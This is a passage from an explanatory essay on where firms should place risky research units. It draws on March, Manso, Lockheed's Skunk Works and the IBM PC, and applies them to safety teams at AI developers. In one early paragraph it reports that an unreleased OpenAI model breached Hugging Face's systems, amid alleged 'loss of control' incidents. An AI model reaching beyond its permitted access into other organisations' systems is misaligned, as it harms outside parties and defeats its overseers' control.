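# Where to place risky research units: autonomy, ties to leadership, and AI safety teams

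## What it means to place a risky research unit

Firms that take on uncertain or dangerous work have to decide where to put the people who do it. Some give the group its own building, staff and rules and leave it largely alone. Others keep it inside an ordinary department, or set it apart but have its head report directly to top managers. Management scholars have written about versions of this choice since the 1960s, mostly about companies that wanted to develop new products while still selling the old ones. Companies that build advanced AI models now face this choice with their safety teams, which study the models' dangers, test for them, and advise or decide on release.

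A unit's placement in a firm means whom it answers to and how much it may do without asking. The right placement depends a good deal on the kind of risk the unit's work carries.

### Two meanings of "risky"

In most writing on management, risky work is work with an uncertain payoff. Ciba Vision, a contact-lens maker owned by the Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy, took on such work in 1991. *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) describes how its president, Glenn Bradley, cancelled dozens of small projects on conventional lenses and put the whole corporate research budget into six attempts at something radically new, four products and two manufacturing processes. If all six had failed, Ciba Vision and its owner would have taken the loss.

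Work can also be risky because it is hazardous, meaning that it may injure people who have no part in it. The severe harms listed in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include a model's contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Smaller harms to outsiders have already happened. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who alleges that the breach is one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

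When a research unit is risky only because its payoff is uncertain, the firm has reason to shield it. The firm is risking its own money and can cap the loss by capping the budget. The main danger is that impatient managers may end the project before anyone could know whether it works. There is more reason to watch a unit whose work could harm outsiders. Capping the budget doesn't cap that harm, and a firm that keeps the profit while others bear part of the loss has too little reason to be careful. A unit that nobody inspects can also go wrong for a long time before anyone else finds out.

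Many units carry both risks. A team that trains a large AI model may spend a fortune and get nothing useful, or it may get a model that does damage. Both arguments still apply to such a team, because a firm can free it from sales targets without freeing it from inspection. But acting on one argument can make it harder to act on the other. Inspection takes time, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases. And a manager who can stop a project for being dangerous can usually stop it for being unprofitable too.

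### Exploration and exploitation

The case for shielding uncertain work owes most to James March, an organisation theorist at Stanford. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) divided what organisations do into exploration and exploitation. Exploration is work whose results are uncertain and distant, such as research into a technology that nobody has yet sold. Exploitation is improving and selling what the firm already does well. A firm needs both. If it only explores, it pays for experiments but never gets good enough at anything to profit from them, and if it only exploits, it gets stuck with the best method it already knows, even when better ones exist.

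March argued that organisations which learn from experience drift towards exploitation, even when nobody in them is foolish. Exploitation brings returns sooner and more reliably, and its results appear close to the people who produced them, so managers can see whom to credit. An engineer who cuts the cost of an existing lens may see the saving in the department's accounts within the year. Ciba Vision's more adventurous work, by contrast, produced a drug for macular degeneration, an eye disease. About ten years after the change of strategy, the drug was on its way to becoming a billion-dollar business. But Ciba Vision had by then transferred it to the pharmaceutical unit of its parent company, renamed Novartis, and the revenue went there.

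The drift reinforces itself because a firm's return from an activity depends on both the activity's potential and the firm's current skill at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the return is the product of the two. An old method with a potential of 10 and 90% proficiency yields 9, while a new method with a potential of 20 and 30% proficiency yields 6. A manager who goes by this year's results picks the old method. Practice then raises proficiency at the old method to 95% and its yield to 9.5, while the new method stays at 6 because nobody has practised it. The new method would yield more if proficiency at it rose above 47.5%, but the firm never reaches that level because each year's choice, though sensible on that year's results, makes switching look worse.

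Firms make part of this choice openly, when they pick investments, and part of it almost without noticing, when they set targets and decide how to pay people. Where to place a research group mostly falls in the second part. If the group reports to a manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales, it will tend to lose arguments over funding, whatever senior leaders intended.

March's argument doesn't imply that a firm should always favor exploration. He stresses how hard it is to say what the right balance is, and a good project that lacks money can look much like a bad one for years. His argument gives a firm a reason to judge uncertain work by different measures from the rest of its business, but no rule for when to stop funding it.

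### What a firm decides when it places a unit

People often call a unit "autonomous" as if autonomy came in a single quantity. It helps to break placement into six parts:

- reporting line: whom the unit's head answers to, and who can dismiss that person;
- budget: who sets it, and whether the unit must compete for it with established businesses;
- staff and site: whether the unit hires its own people and works in its own space;
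- rules: which of the firm's ordinary procedures, pay scales and performance measures apply;
- access to information: what the unit may see of the firm's work, and what others may see of the unit's;
- decision rights: what the unit may do, or stop others from doing, without permission.

A unit can be independent in some ways but not others. In 1995 Tom Curley, the publisher of the newspaper USA Today, asked Lorraine Cichowski to start an online news service, USAToday.com. She hired from outside, put her staff on a different floor from the newspaper's and gave them their own roles and incentives. This made the service highly independent in staff, location and rules, but it shared a budget with the newspaper, which took most of the money. The service ran short of cash and began to lose talented people. Cichowski had a seat on Curley's executive team, but as O'Reilly and Tushman tell it, the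 other members saw her unit as a competitor and had little reason to help. A unit may therefore report to top leadership and still get very little support.

Access to information matters more for hazardous work than it did at USAToday.com. Cichowski could have kept her plans from the newsroom without endangering anyone, but a laboratory that handles dangerous material can't reasonably claim the same privacy, however good the case for giving it its own building and funding.

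### Five designs

Some combinations of these parts are common enough to have names. O'Reilly and Tushman looked at 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation in 15 business units and sorted them into four designs. *Organizational designs and innovation streams* (Tushman, Smith and colleagues, 2010) compares designs, including the spin-out, and distinguishes them by how far the firm separates the unit from the rest and at what level it integrates the unit's work with everything else.

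| Design | How far the unit stands apart | Who connects it to the rest of the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a functional department | Hardly at all; the usual structure and managers apply | The department's own managers |
| Cross-functional team | Somewhat; members come from several departments and work outside the usual hierarchy | Mainly the members themselves |
| Separate unit with a senior tie | Far; it has its own processes, structure and culture | Top managers responsible for both old and new work |
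| Separate unit without a senior tie | Far, and outside the management hierarchy too | Nobody in particular |
| Spin-out | Completely; it becomes a company of its own | Contracts or a shareholding, if anything |

A senior tie is a direct link between a separate unit and top managers who fund it, protect it and connect it to the rest of the firm. At Ciba Vision, Bradley let each new project team hire its own staff and choose its own reward system. One team worked in Germany and another in Atlanta, in a different building from the conventional-lens business. The teams still had a senior tie because their leaders all sat in on Bradley's executive meetings and reported to one vice president, Adrian Hunter, who knew the conventional-lens business well and handled its conflicts with the new one.

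O'Reilly and Tushman recommend this design because of its success rate in their sample. Academics call it structural ambidexterity, after the ability to use both hands equally well. In *Organizational Ambidexterity*, Hill (2023) traces the metaphor to a 1976 work by Robert Duncan.

A separate unit without a tie to leadership is easy to set up but also easy to ignore. Many research and business-development groups have failed to get their ideas accepted because they lacked links to the core business, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization*. A skunkworks, named after Lockheed's aircraft shop, is a small project team that the firm exempts from most of its ordinary rules and often keeps secret. It may or may not have a tie to leadership. Cichowski came to want a spin-out. Curley thought the unit was already too distant, and in 2000 he replaced her,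 kept the online staff separate, and had the heads of print, online and television meet every day.

The table leaves out contextual ambidexterity because it needs no special unit. Members of one ordinary unit divide their time between exploring and exploiting, and managers try to create conditions in which they will do both. In *Organizational Ambidexterity*, Raisch, Birkinshaw and colleagues (2009) set out the criticisms of both separate units and contextual ambidexterity. Separate units create no value until somebody recombines their work with the firm's existing business. People who do both jobs in one unit bring the same experience and values to each, so they find it hard to explore anything fundamentally different. Raisch and colleagues conclude that firms need some of both approaches and that the balance varies with the task.

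A unit's autonomy can also change over time. Some firms have drawn their separate units back in as an innovation matured, while Nespresso, a Nestlé coffee business, stayed fully autonomous for more than two decades. Even if a unit keeps its place on the organization chart, its work can change. A successful unit grows, attracts competitors and has to spend more of its effort on efficiency, so a unit set up to explore may end up mostly exploiting.

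All five designs come from research on uncertain payoffs. If a unit is hazardous, its tie to senior leadership can be awkward, because the executive who protects it from the rest of the firm may also be the one who would have to shut it down.

### Safety teams at AI developers

A safety team at an AI developer doesn't fit neatly under either meaning of "risky", because the term "safety team" covers three jobs. OpenAI's published documents show these jobs fairly clearly.

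One job is long-term research into how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than today's. In 2023 OpenAI had a team for it called Superalignment. This research is exploration in March's sense, because its results are uncertain, may be years away, and may benefit the whole field more than the firm that paid for them.

Another job is testing models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's governance framework sorts the results into tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, the middle tier is help that would let a novice create a known threat, and the top tier includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Testers can't measure these abilities directly, so they use proxies. OpenAI treats a single round of results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since prompting or equipping it better may draw out more. When OpenAI advertised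 for a head of preparedness within its Safety Systems organisation, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the work covered threat models, capability tests and risk thresholds. After release, what OpenAI (2025) calls its platform safety teams monitor how people use the models and act against abuse.

The remaining job is to advise or decide on release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and can advise approving a release or ask for more tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision to approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees that decision. Such an adviser has less power than somebody with a hold right, who can stop a training run or release until a named person or body overrules them. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework,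 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November the company described three stages (research, use by its own employees, and outside release) with a mandatory safety review before a model moves from one to the next. It said only that the advisory group "may" review its determinations.

Researchers who need their company to wait years for results thus share a label, and sometimes a team, with people who test or advise on others' work. The first version of OpenAI's framework, in 2023, assigned its Preparedness team research, testing, monitoring, forecasting and regular reports to the advisory group. Team names are also an unreliable guide to who does what. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026)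 reports that the company put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety that same month. OpenAI disputes the Financial Times report and says the Preparedness team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither account specifies who now sets the testers' budget, what the testers may see, or whether anyone has to wait for their results.

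## How separation protects uncertain work

Giving a research unit its own staff, rules and measures creates some costly duplication and makes the unit harder to coordinate with the rest of the firm. Three arguments support doing it anyway when the work is uncertain. Separation preserves different beliefs within the firm. It stops urgent business from taking the unit's money and its managers' attention. It also lets the firm judge the unit on several years' results instead of one year's. Most of the theory comes from simulations and economic models, but researchers have tested the third argument on people.

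### Keeping different beliefs alive

March's 1991 article distinguishing exploration from exploitation also describes a small computer simulation of how people in a firm learn from one another. Reality in the simulation is a string of 30 values, each either 1 or −1, that nobody can observe directly. Each of 50 people holds a belief about every value, recorded as 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The firm also has a shared code, which represents its accepted procedures and norms and has an entry for each value. People start with random beliefs, and the code starts blank.

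In each period, anyone who disagrees with an entry in the code adopts it with probability p1, which measures how quickly the firm socialises its staff. Where the code is blank, people keep their own view. The code also changes in response to the people whose beliefs currently match reality better than its entries do. If those among them who disagree with an entry outnumber those who agree by k, the entry stays the same with probability (1 − p2)^k, where p2 is the code's learning rate. With p2 at 0.5 and k at 3, the entry stays the same one time in eight.

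The process stops when everybody agrees with the code. They may all be wrong about some of the values, but they can't improve any further, because the code only improves when somebody better informed disagrees with it. March ran the simulation 80 times at each setting. Final knowledge was by far the highest when the code learned quickly from people who were slow to adopt it.

Fast socialisation does harm even though it helps each person at first. The code is usually more accurate than the average employee, so an employee who adopts it gains. But suppose the code is wrong on one entry and ten people have it right. If p1 is 0.9, only one of the ten, on average, still holds the right belief after one period. If p1 is 0.1, nine still hold it after one period and about six after five, so the slower firm has much longer to notice that the ten were right.

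March also found that a firm with a mix of fast and slow learners ended up knowing more than a uniform firm with the same average learning rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so nobody had a selfish reason to be slow. March's simulation has no separate units, but this result suggests that a firm could use them to put some people where they will pick up its habits slowly, since it can't rely on people to stay unconventional when learning faster would benefit them.

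Hiring can have some of the same effect. When socialisation was fast, moderate turnover improved the code, even though newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. Turnover mattered even more when reality kept changing. When each value had a 2% chance of flipping every period, a firm that never replaced anyone ended up with a code no better than guesswork, while a firm that replaced about a tenth of its people each period kept a moderately accurate one. A separate unit that keeps the same staff for many years could presumably develop its own orthodoxy and go stale in the same way.

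### Why a few links beat both extremes

In March's model, people learn only through the shared code. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, removed the code and let people learn directly from their contacts, so they could vary how separate the groups were. They later published the work as *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*. In the 2006 version, each person holds 100 beliefs and has links to six others in a small group. The simulation then redirects each link, with probability β, to a random person outside the group. At β = 0 the groups are nearly isolated. At β = 1 so many links cross between groups that the groups effectively disappear.

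Each period, people look at their contacts who score higher than they do. On each of the 100 points, they have a 0.3 probability of adopting the majority belief among those contacts. They can tell who is doing better but not which beliefs are responsible.

The scoring rule makes the problem hard. Beliefs come in 20 blocks of five, and a block earns 5 points if all five beliefs are right and nothing otherwise, so the highest possible score is 100. March's simulation in effect used blocks of one, where every correct belief counts by itself. Blocks of five are closer to inventing a machine, which may not run at all if one of its five parts is wrong, and they make an almost finished idea look worthless.

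Fang and colleagues ran each setting 100 times. Final scores were highest when about 10% of the links crossed between groups, and they fell as that share rose towards 100%. Nearly isolated groups did worse, and their results varied much more from run to run. The average score was close to zero when the researchers cut every link between groups, and about 36.7 when they linked everybody to everybody.

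Arithmetic on these settings shows why complete isolation does so badly. Someone who picks at random among three values has a 1 in 243 chance of getting a whole block right. In a group of seven people with 20 blocks each, there is about a 56% chance that nobody starts with even one correct block. Everyone in such a group then scores zero, and because nobody outperforms anybody else, nobody ever learns anything. The firm as a whole starts with much more knowledge. The paper gives the number of people as 280 in its text and 1,000 in its appendix, but even with 280, at least one person has the right answer to about 14 of the 20 blocks.

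When everyone is connected to everyone else, the same few high scorers influence the whole group at once, and good ideas held by a minority disappear before anyone can combine them with other good ideas.

In a toy version small enough to follow by hand, nine people in three teams work on a problem with four blocks, each worth 5 points.

| Team | Correct blocks at the start | Scores |
|---|---|---|
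| One | Ana and Ben each have blocks 1, 2 and 3; a third member has none | 15, 15, 0 |
| Two | Carla has blocks 1, 2 and 4; the other two have none | 15, 0, 0 |
| Three | Dev has blocks 3 and 4; the other two have none | 10, 0, 0 |

In each round, everyone copies the majority answer on each block among the people they can see who score higher. If those people split evenly on a block, the person choosing keeps their own answer. To keep things simple, copying always succeeds, and everyone who gets a block wrong has the same wrong answer.

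- If the teams are isolated, each copies its own best member. After one round teams one and two score 15 per person and team three scores 10, an average of 13.3. Nobody can see anyone better, so learning stops.
- If everyone can see everyone, Dev sees Ana, Ben and Carla. Two of the three have block 4 wrong, so he drops his correct answer. The beginners see those three and Dev, who split two against two on block 4, so they keep their own wrong answer. After one round everybody scores 15. Carla is now the only one who has block 4 right, and nobody copies her because she scores no higher than they do.
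- If only Dev has outside links, one to Ana and one to Carla, he adopts blocks 1 and 2, on which they agree. They disagree on blocks 3 and 4, so he keeps his own answers, which are right. He now scores 20. Ana, Carla and Dev's teammates copy him in the second round, and everyone else follows in the third.

Full connection settles fastest in this example, but the two links lead to a better result. The starting positions were chosen to show this. If Ben had known nothing, full connection would have brought everyone to 20 in two rounds. The averages over many random starts in Fang and colleagues' simulation are therefore better evidence than any single example. Their result also held over a fairly broad range of β, so a firm wouldn't need to hit exactly 10%.

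### Protecting money and attention

A research unit may have excellent ideas and still lose its staff to more urgent work. In the theories of decision-making that March reviews, people usually look for alternatives when results fall below a target and search less when results are slightly above it. A manager who runs both an established product and a research project therefore has little reason to think about the research while the product is meeting its targets. When the product is in trouble, fixing it will often seem quicker than turning to the research.

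Shared budgets can also discourage managers from trying new projects. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) cites a 2010 study by Seru that found evidence that senior managers in conglomerates are more reluctant to invest in novel projects because headquarters may move resources elsewhere if the projects fail. A manager can therefore lose much more than the money spent on a failed experiment, since the failure may shrink next year's budget for everything else.

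Bank of America tried to remove that penalty. As Manso recounts, it created a central fund to pay for experiments, so that a failure wouldn't hurt a division's budget, and it used 25 of its branches to test new services on real customers. It gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained why they had been so careful: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." Top executives considered raising the target to 40%.

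The bank had protected the team's budget, but the team still needed its colleagues' goodwill and chose safer experiments to keep it. One company's experience can't show how common this problem is, but it does show that a firm can protect a budget without moving anyone to another site, and that a protected budget alone may not make people bold. One reason Fang and colleagues give for some isolation is that a new-product team in constant contact with the rest of the firm may come under pressure to conform to existing practices.

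### Judging the work over a longer period

Protected funding does little for a unit that expects to close after its first bad year. Manso's main result concerns how an employer should pay and retain people whose early attempts will probably fail. In each of the model's two periods, an employee can use a conventional method, try a new one, or shirk. The employer sees only whether the employee succeeds or fails. Everyone knows the conventional method's chance of success. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, it is probably the better of the two.

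As an invented example, suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time, so it yields one success on average over two periods. The new method has a 45% chance on the first try. If it succeeds, the employee sticks with it and has a 70% chance the next time. If it fails, the employee goes back to the conventional method. The expected number of successes is 0.45 + (0.45 × 0.7) + (0.55 × 0.5), or 1.04. The firm gains slightly if the employee tries the new method, though the first period will probably look worse.

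A bonus for success in the first period encourages the employee to use the conventional method, which has a 50% chance of earning it, compared with 45% for the new method. A bonus for two successes in a row favors the new method, which has a 31.5% chance of earning it, compared with 25% for the conventional one. The best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for early success alone and pays well for success that lasts. Under this contract, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is especially likely to fail at first, it can make sense to pay for an early failure, because failure is then the clearest sign that the employee tried it. But paying for failure alone would also reward people who did no work, so the employer has to combine it with pay for later success.

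The employee must also believe the promise. After a failure, an employer may find it cheaper to dismiss the person, and an employee who foresees this will avoid risk from the start. Manso shows that a series of one-period contracts works as well as a long contract for conventional work, but that for exploration the short contracts cost more and sometimes can't work at all. The threat of dismissal can also help by discouraging idleness, so its overall effect depends on whether the employee is more tempted to shirk or to fall back on the familiar method.

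Explorers in the model also need prompt feedback, because someone who doesn't know that the first attempt failed can't decide to change course. A firm that sets up a distant laboratory and then ignores it for five years may tolerate failure, but it doesn't give researchers the feedback they need.

A separate unit is one practical way to supply these terms, though the model doesn't require one. Managers would find it awkward to pay this year's bonuses to half a department but not the other. At Bank of America, the team running the experiments worked under very different incentives from the rest of the staff.

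Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the pay result in laboratory experiments with 379 subjects. In the main experiment, subjects ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for a stand in the business district, but the most profitable location was by the school, where almost everything in that strategy was wrong. Of the subjects who received half the profits from only the last ten periods, 80% ended up by the school, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those who received half the profits throughout. When the researchers threatened to end the experiment early after poor profits, the 80% fell to 45%. Promising compensation to anyone whose experiment ended early raised it to 65%.

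*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American biologists and found a pattern similar to the one in the hour-long lemonade stand task. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, typically gives three- to five-year grants for specified projects and tends not to renew them if results disappoint. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, chooses people instead of projects. It usually appoints them for five years, renews most of them at least once, and lets them change direction. If it ends an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years while the scientist looks for other funding.

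HHMI's tolerance has limits. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second. Scientists with better results in the preceding term were more likely to survive the second review, but no more likely to survive the first, which is roughly the optimal pattern in Manso's model.

Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because HHMI picks people who are already outstanding, they compared these scientists with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes rather than with ordinary biologists. Most of the prize winners still depended on NIH funding. The researchers dropped scientists who had no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output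 changed after the appointment date.

By this method, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%. The effect was larger for influential work, with 55% more papers among the most-cited 5% and about 96% more among the most-cited 1%. In a simpler comparison, HHMI scientists also had more flops, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Their topics were newer and overlapped less with their previous research.

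The two groups' output stayed close for about three years after appointment, and the HHMI group pulled ahead only after four or five. A manager who reviewed the two groups after three years would have seen little reason to keep paying for the more generous scheme.

HHMI didn't choose scientists at random, and its selectors may have been good at spotting people who were about to attempt something new, though the increase in flops makes talent alone a less likely explanation. HHMI also gave its scientists a lot of money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees did. Because HHMI provides long appointments, freedom, good feedback and generous funding together, the study can't separate their effects. These scientists stayed in their own universities, so the result supports long horizons and freedom of direction much more directly than it supports a separate building or organisation.

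### What the models leave out

Both simulations assume that people can recognise better performance. March's code moves towards the people who know more, and the people in Fang and colleagues' model compare scores without error. A research unit that is five years from a result has no score to compare. Its contacts may copy whoever looks successful, usually the established business, so early contact could be more damaging in a real firm than in a simulated one. The general conclusion that a firm needs both some difference and some contact still holds, but the 10% figure doesn't transfer to real firms because it comes from a model in which everyone can tell who is performing better.

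Both simulations also leave out office politics. Nobody hides a good idea or blocks a rival, and there is no money to fight over. Anjos and Reagans add some politics in a later model, in *Networks in the balance*, where a manager decides which projects get capital and workers prefer projects with larger budgets. Politics strengthens the case for a protected budget, because other managers have a motive to take the money, as the newspaper's managers did at USAToday.com. But it weakens the case for distance, because a unit has few allies if nobody knows its work.

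The simulations also assume that moving a result from one group to another takes no effort. In a firm, someone has to retrain staff, change production and persuade managers to give up methods that work. *Balance Within and Across Domains*, a study of software firms' alliances, lists conflicting routines and competition for resources among the drawbacks of separating units that explore from units that exploit. These difficulties make contact between groups more important than the simulations imply, since a single link may not be enough to carry a large change. It is still unclear who should provide that contact. Fang and colleagues' links run between ordinary members chosen at random, not to a chief executive, so their result supports letting engineers in different units talk to one another as much as it supports having the unit's head report to the top.

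For hazardous work, the most serious omission from these models is harm to outsiders. A wrong belief in the simulations lowers somebody's score, and a failure in Manso's model reduces the employer's output, but neither affects anyone else. March did warn that what is good for an organisation may be bad for the society around it, and another part of the same article shows how. When many firms compete and only the best one wins, a firm can gain by making its results more variable, even if they get worse on average, because this raises its small chance of an exceptional success. March notes that several independent projects may beat one coordinated effort for this reason. If the work is hazardous, the same variability also makes an exceptionally bad result more likely, and outsiders may bear most of the harm.

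Tolerance for failure therefore makes sense only when the firm itself bears the consequences. A laboratory can promise its researchers that three years without a discovery won't end their careers, and still dismiss someone for skipping a containment check.

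## Skunkworks and separate laboratories

Lockheed founded the original Skunk Works, an aircraft workshop in California, during the Second World War. Under the rules its founder wrote down, a few people supervised the engineers closely and everyone else kept out. Managers tend to remember it instead as a place where gifted engineers did well because nobody bothered them. IBM, Xerox, Peugeot-Citroën and Google later set up or bought separate units. Much of their trouble began when a unit's work or people had to move back into the rest of the firm.

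### Lockheed in 1943

In June 1943 the US Army asked Lockheed for a jet fighter to counter the one Germany was developing. Kelly Johnson, a 33-year-old engineer, delivered a proposal a month later. According to Lockheed Martin's own history, *The Skunk Works® Legacy*, work began about four months before the formal contract arrived. The factory had no spare room, so the team worked in a rented circus tent next to a plant that gave off a strong smell. One engineer answered the phone with "Skonk Works", the name of a foul-smelling brewery in a comic strip, and his colleagues started using the name too.

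Johnson had the support of Lockheed's senior managers. Rich, who later succeeded Johnson, recalls in the memoir *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson* that the company's president, Robert Gross, let Johnson take staff from other projects. Senior managers then let him run both the team and the aircraft project as he saw fit. His 23 engineers and 103 mechanics finished the prototype, the XP-80, in 143 days, and it first flew in January 1944.

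Most accounts give the figure of 143 days, but they disagree about the deadline and the number of engineers. Lockheed says the team finished seven days before the deadline. Rich says it finished 37 days ahead of schedule, but he also mentions an agreement to deliver in 90 days, which the team would have missed by almost two months. Rich counts 23 engineers, while Oltra, Donada and Alegre (2021) count 43 in *Facilitating radical innovation through secret technology-oriented skunkworks projects*. They also write that the engineers worked with "no managerial oversight", which is hard to reconcile with how Johnson said such a unit should run.

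### What Johnson's rules required

Johnson set out his method in 14 rules, which Lockheed says its engineers still use. The first rule sets the manager's reporting line, and the others cover matters such as staff, reports, costs, inspection and security. Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules* pairs most of the freedoms it grants with an obligation.

| Subject | What the unit's manager gained | What the manager still owed |
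|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Practically complete control of the programme | Answering to a division president or someone higher |
| Staff | A small number of good people | Keeping to 10–25% of the usual headcount |
| Paperwork | As few reports as possible | A thorough record of important work |
| Money | Timely funding, without repeated requests | A monthly review of costs so far and costs to come |
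| Specifications | Permission to ignore some military requirements | A list of those requirements in advance, with reasons |
| Inspection | Less duplicated checking | An inspection system that the Air Force and Navy had approved |
| Customer | A small military project office to deal with | Close contact with that office every day |

Johnson wanted managers to restrict the number of people with any connection to a project "in an almost vicious manner". A project that would normally employ 400 people would get between 40 and 100. Another rule required firms to reward people in ways that didn't depend on how many others they supervised. Otherwise, the surest way for an ambitious engineer to earn more would have been to hire more staff.

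A small team was also easier to supervise. The manager of a 50-person team can know what each person is doing without asking for written reports. The customer's office had to be small too, because in a large one every specialist can ask for a change or a briefing, and the contractor has to satisfy them all. Johnson asked for an office that was small but "strong", so the military kept its influence over the aircraft with far fewer officers.

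The monthly cost review covered what the team had spent, what it had committed to spend, and how much more it expected to need before the end. The forecast matters most because it can reveal an overrun while someone can still act on it. Suppose a project has a budget of $10 million, has spent $4 million and has signed orders for another $3 million. A manager who looks only at those sums sees $3 million to spare. But if the remaining work will cost another $5 million, the project is heading for a $2 million overrun.

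Rich's recollections fit the rules. Johnson allowed mistakes, but he expected people to report them at once and suggest a remedy. He sent back about $2 million of a $20 million contract for the U-2 spy plane. He also returned development contracts several times because early work showed the proposed aircraft wouldn't be effective. Few heads of research units volunteer to end their own projects, so a firm that copies the Skunk Works can't count on finding one who will.

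The arrangement relies heavily on the judgement of a few people, and few others are in a position to notice when they misjudge a project. In late 2024 Lockheed Martin, Lockheed's successor, took a $555 million loss on a classified aircraft programme after a review found that engineering and integration would cost more than planned. The problems came back early in 2025, and that July Lockheed Martin (2025) reported another $950 million loss. Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed Flags $1.6 Billion in Charges as New CFO Digs Deep* (2025) linked the programme to the Skunk Works.

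Breaking Defense's *Lockheed records $1.6B in losses* (2025) describes how the parent company stepped in. Lockheed's new finance chief, Evan Scott, led a second review that examined the programme's assumptions more deeply than the first. The chief executive, Jim Taiclet, brought in experts from across the company and promised closer oversight. Defence Connect's *What's in the box?!* reports that Taiclet credited the programme's own team with finding what forced the company to raise its cost estimate, but he also changed the team's management.

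These losses can't all be blamed on separation. Lockheed had agreed to build very advanced technology under a fixed-price contract, which is risky for any unit. It also lost $665 million that quarter on two helicopter programmes for Canada and Turkey, where the customers needed to restructure the deals. Still, the episode shows that requiring cost forecasts doesn't make them accurate. Secrecy made the problem worse for investors. One analyst complained that Lockheed couldn't say what had gone wrong or how long the programme had left to run.

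When the work is hazardous, Johnson's rules on testing and inspection deserve more caution than his other rules. He insisted that the contractor test its own aircraft in flight, because a firm that doesn't will soon forget how to design them. This is a good way to preserve skill, but it also puts the early tests in the hands of people who badly want the aircraft to pass. That makes the Air Force and Navy's approval of the inspection system more important.

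### The IBM PC

In 1980 IBM had about 40% of the world computer market but no product to compete with the Apple II. Its office in Boca Raton, Florida, had spent two years on a small computer called the Datamaster. *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026) recounts that senior managers kept ordering changes to make it fit IBM's other products. In July Bill Lowe, an executive from that office, told the corporate management committee that IBM's culture made it incapable of building a personal computer. He suggested that IBM put its name on a machine from a company such as Atari.

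Frank Cary, the chief executive, disagreed. He thought the trouble lay in three assumptions his executives had made: that the machine would use only IBM technology, that only IBM's own sales staff would sell it, and that it would carry IBM's full service policies. He gave Lowe a month to plan a computer that IBM could sell within a year. Lowe's group became an Independent Business Unit, which reported directly to Cary and didn't have to accept the three assumptions.

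An internal study found that buying the parts alone through IBM's normal channels would have cost more than the price at which IBM hoped to sell the finished computer. Better engineers in a more distant office couldn't have solved that problem without an exemption from the purchasing rule. With the exemption, the team bought disk drives from Tandon, power supplies from Zenith and a processor from Intel. IBM's own factories could bid like any other supplier. Shops such as ComputerLand sold the machine.

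Lowe soon left for a promotion, and Don Estridge took over. Estridge had little respect for IBM's management habits and used his direct line to the chief executive to fend off demands from vice-presidents. It is not certain who else sponsored the project. *History of Computer Communications* says the management committee and IBM's president, John Opel, gave Lowe his task, but *The IBM PC, Part 1* notes that accounts of the decisive meeting conflict. The accounts agree that the support came from the very top of the company.

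IBM launched the PC in August 1981, about a year after Lowe had promised it. The team had correctly forecast sales of a million in three years, but corporate planners didn't believe this and cut the target to 200,000, which left the machine in short supply for the rest of 1981. The unit answered to the chief executive, but this didn't help with decisions that depended on the rest of IBM.

Success made the unit's position harder. Other executives resented the press attention Estridge received for a business that brought in a small share of IBM's revenue. They also complained that he neither bought their parts nor worked with their sales staff, though Cary had allowed him to do without both. IBM then moved Estridge to a vice-presidency in charge of worldwide manufacturing. According to Cringely's *Chapter Seven*, IBM did this because it could no longer trust him after he broke its rules, even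 though it had ordered him to break them.

In *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2014) give a reason why this sort of conflict grows with success. A new business and an old one in the same company have to share some of its most important assets. This causes little trouble while the new business is small, but as it grows, each side wants to use the assets in ways that hurt the other. IBM's name was one such asset, since many customers bought the PC because they trusted the name. They conclude that IBM effectively crippled the new business by eventually handing control of it to the old one.

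IBM later dropped the design that other manufacturers had copied and introduced a heavily patented one, expecting them to pay for licences. Most of the industry kept the old design. By 1994, according to Communications of the ACM, IBM had lost first place in the personal computer market.

The loss of independence is only one possible cause of this decline. While still independent, the team had met its deadline by using parts anyone could buy and publishing the technical details, which let rivals build compatible machines. IBM also had no exclusive right to the operating system, so Microsoft could sell it to those rivals. More than 20 copies of the PC were on the market or close to it by March 1983, while IBM's own machines were still selling very well. IBM would probably have lost much of its lead whoever ran the unit, though an independent team might have avoided the mistake of abandoning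 the common design.

### Xerox PARC and the return of results

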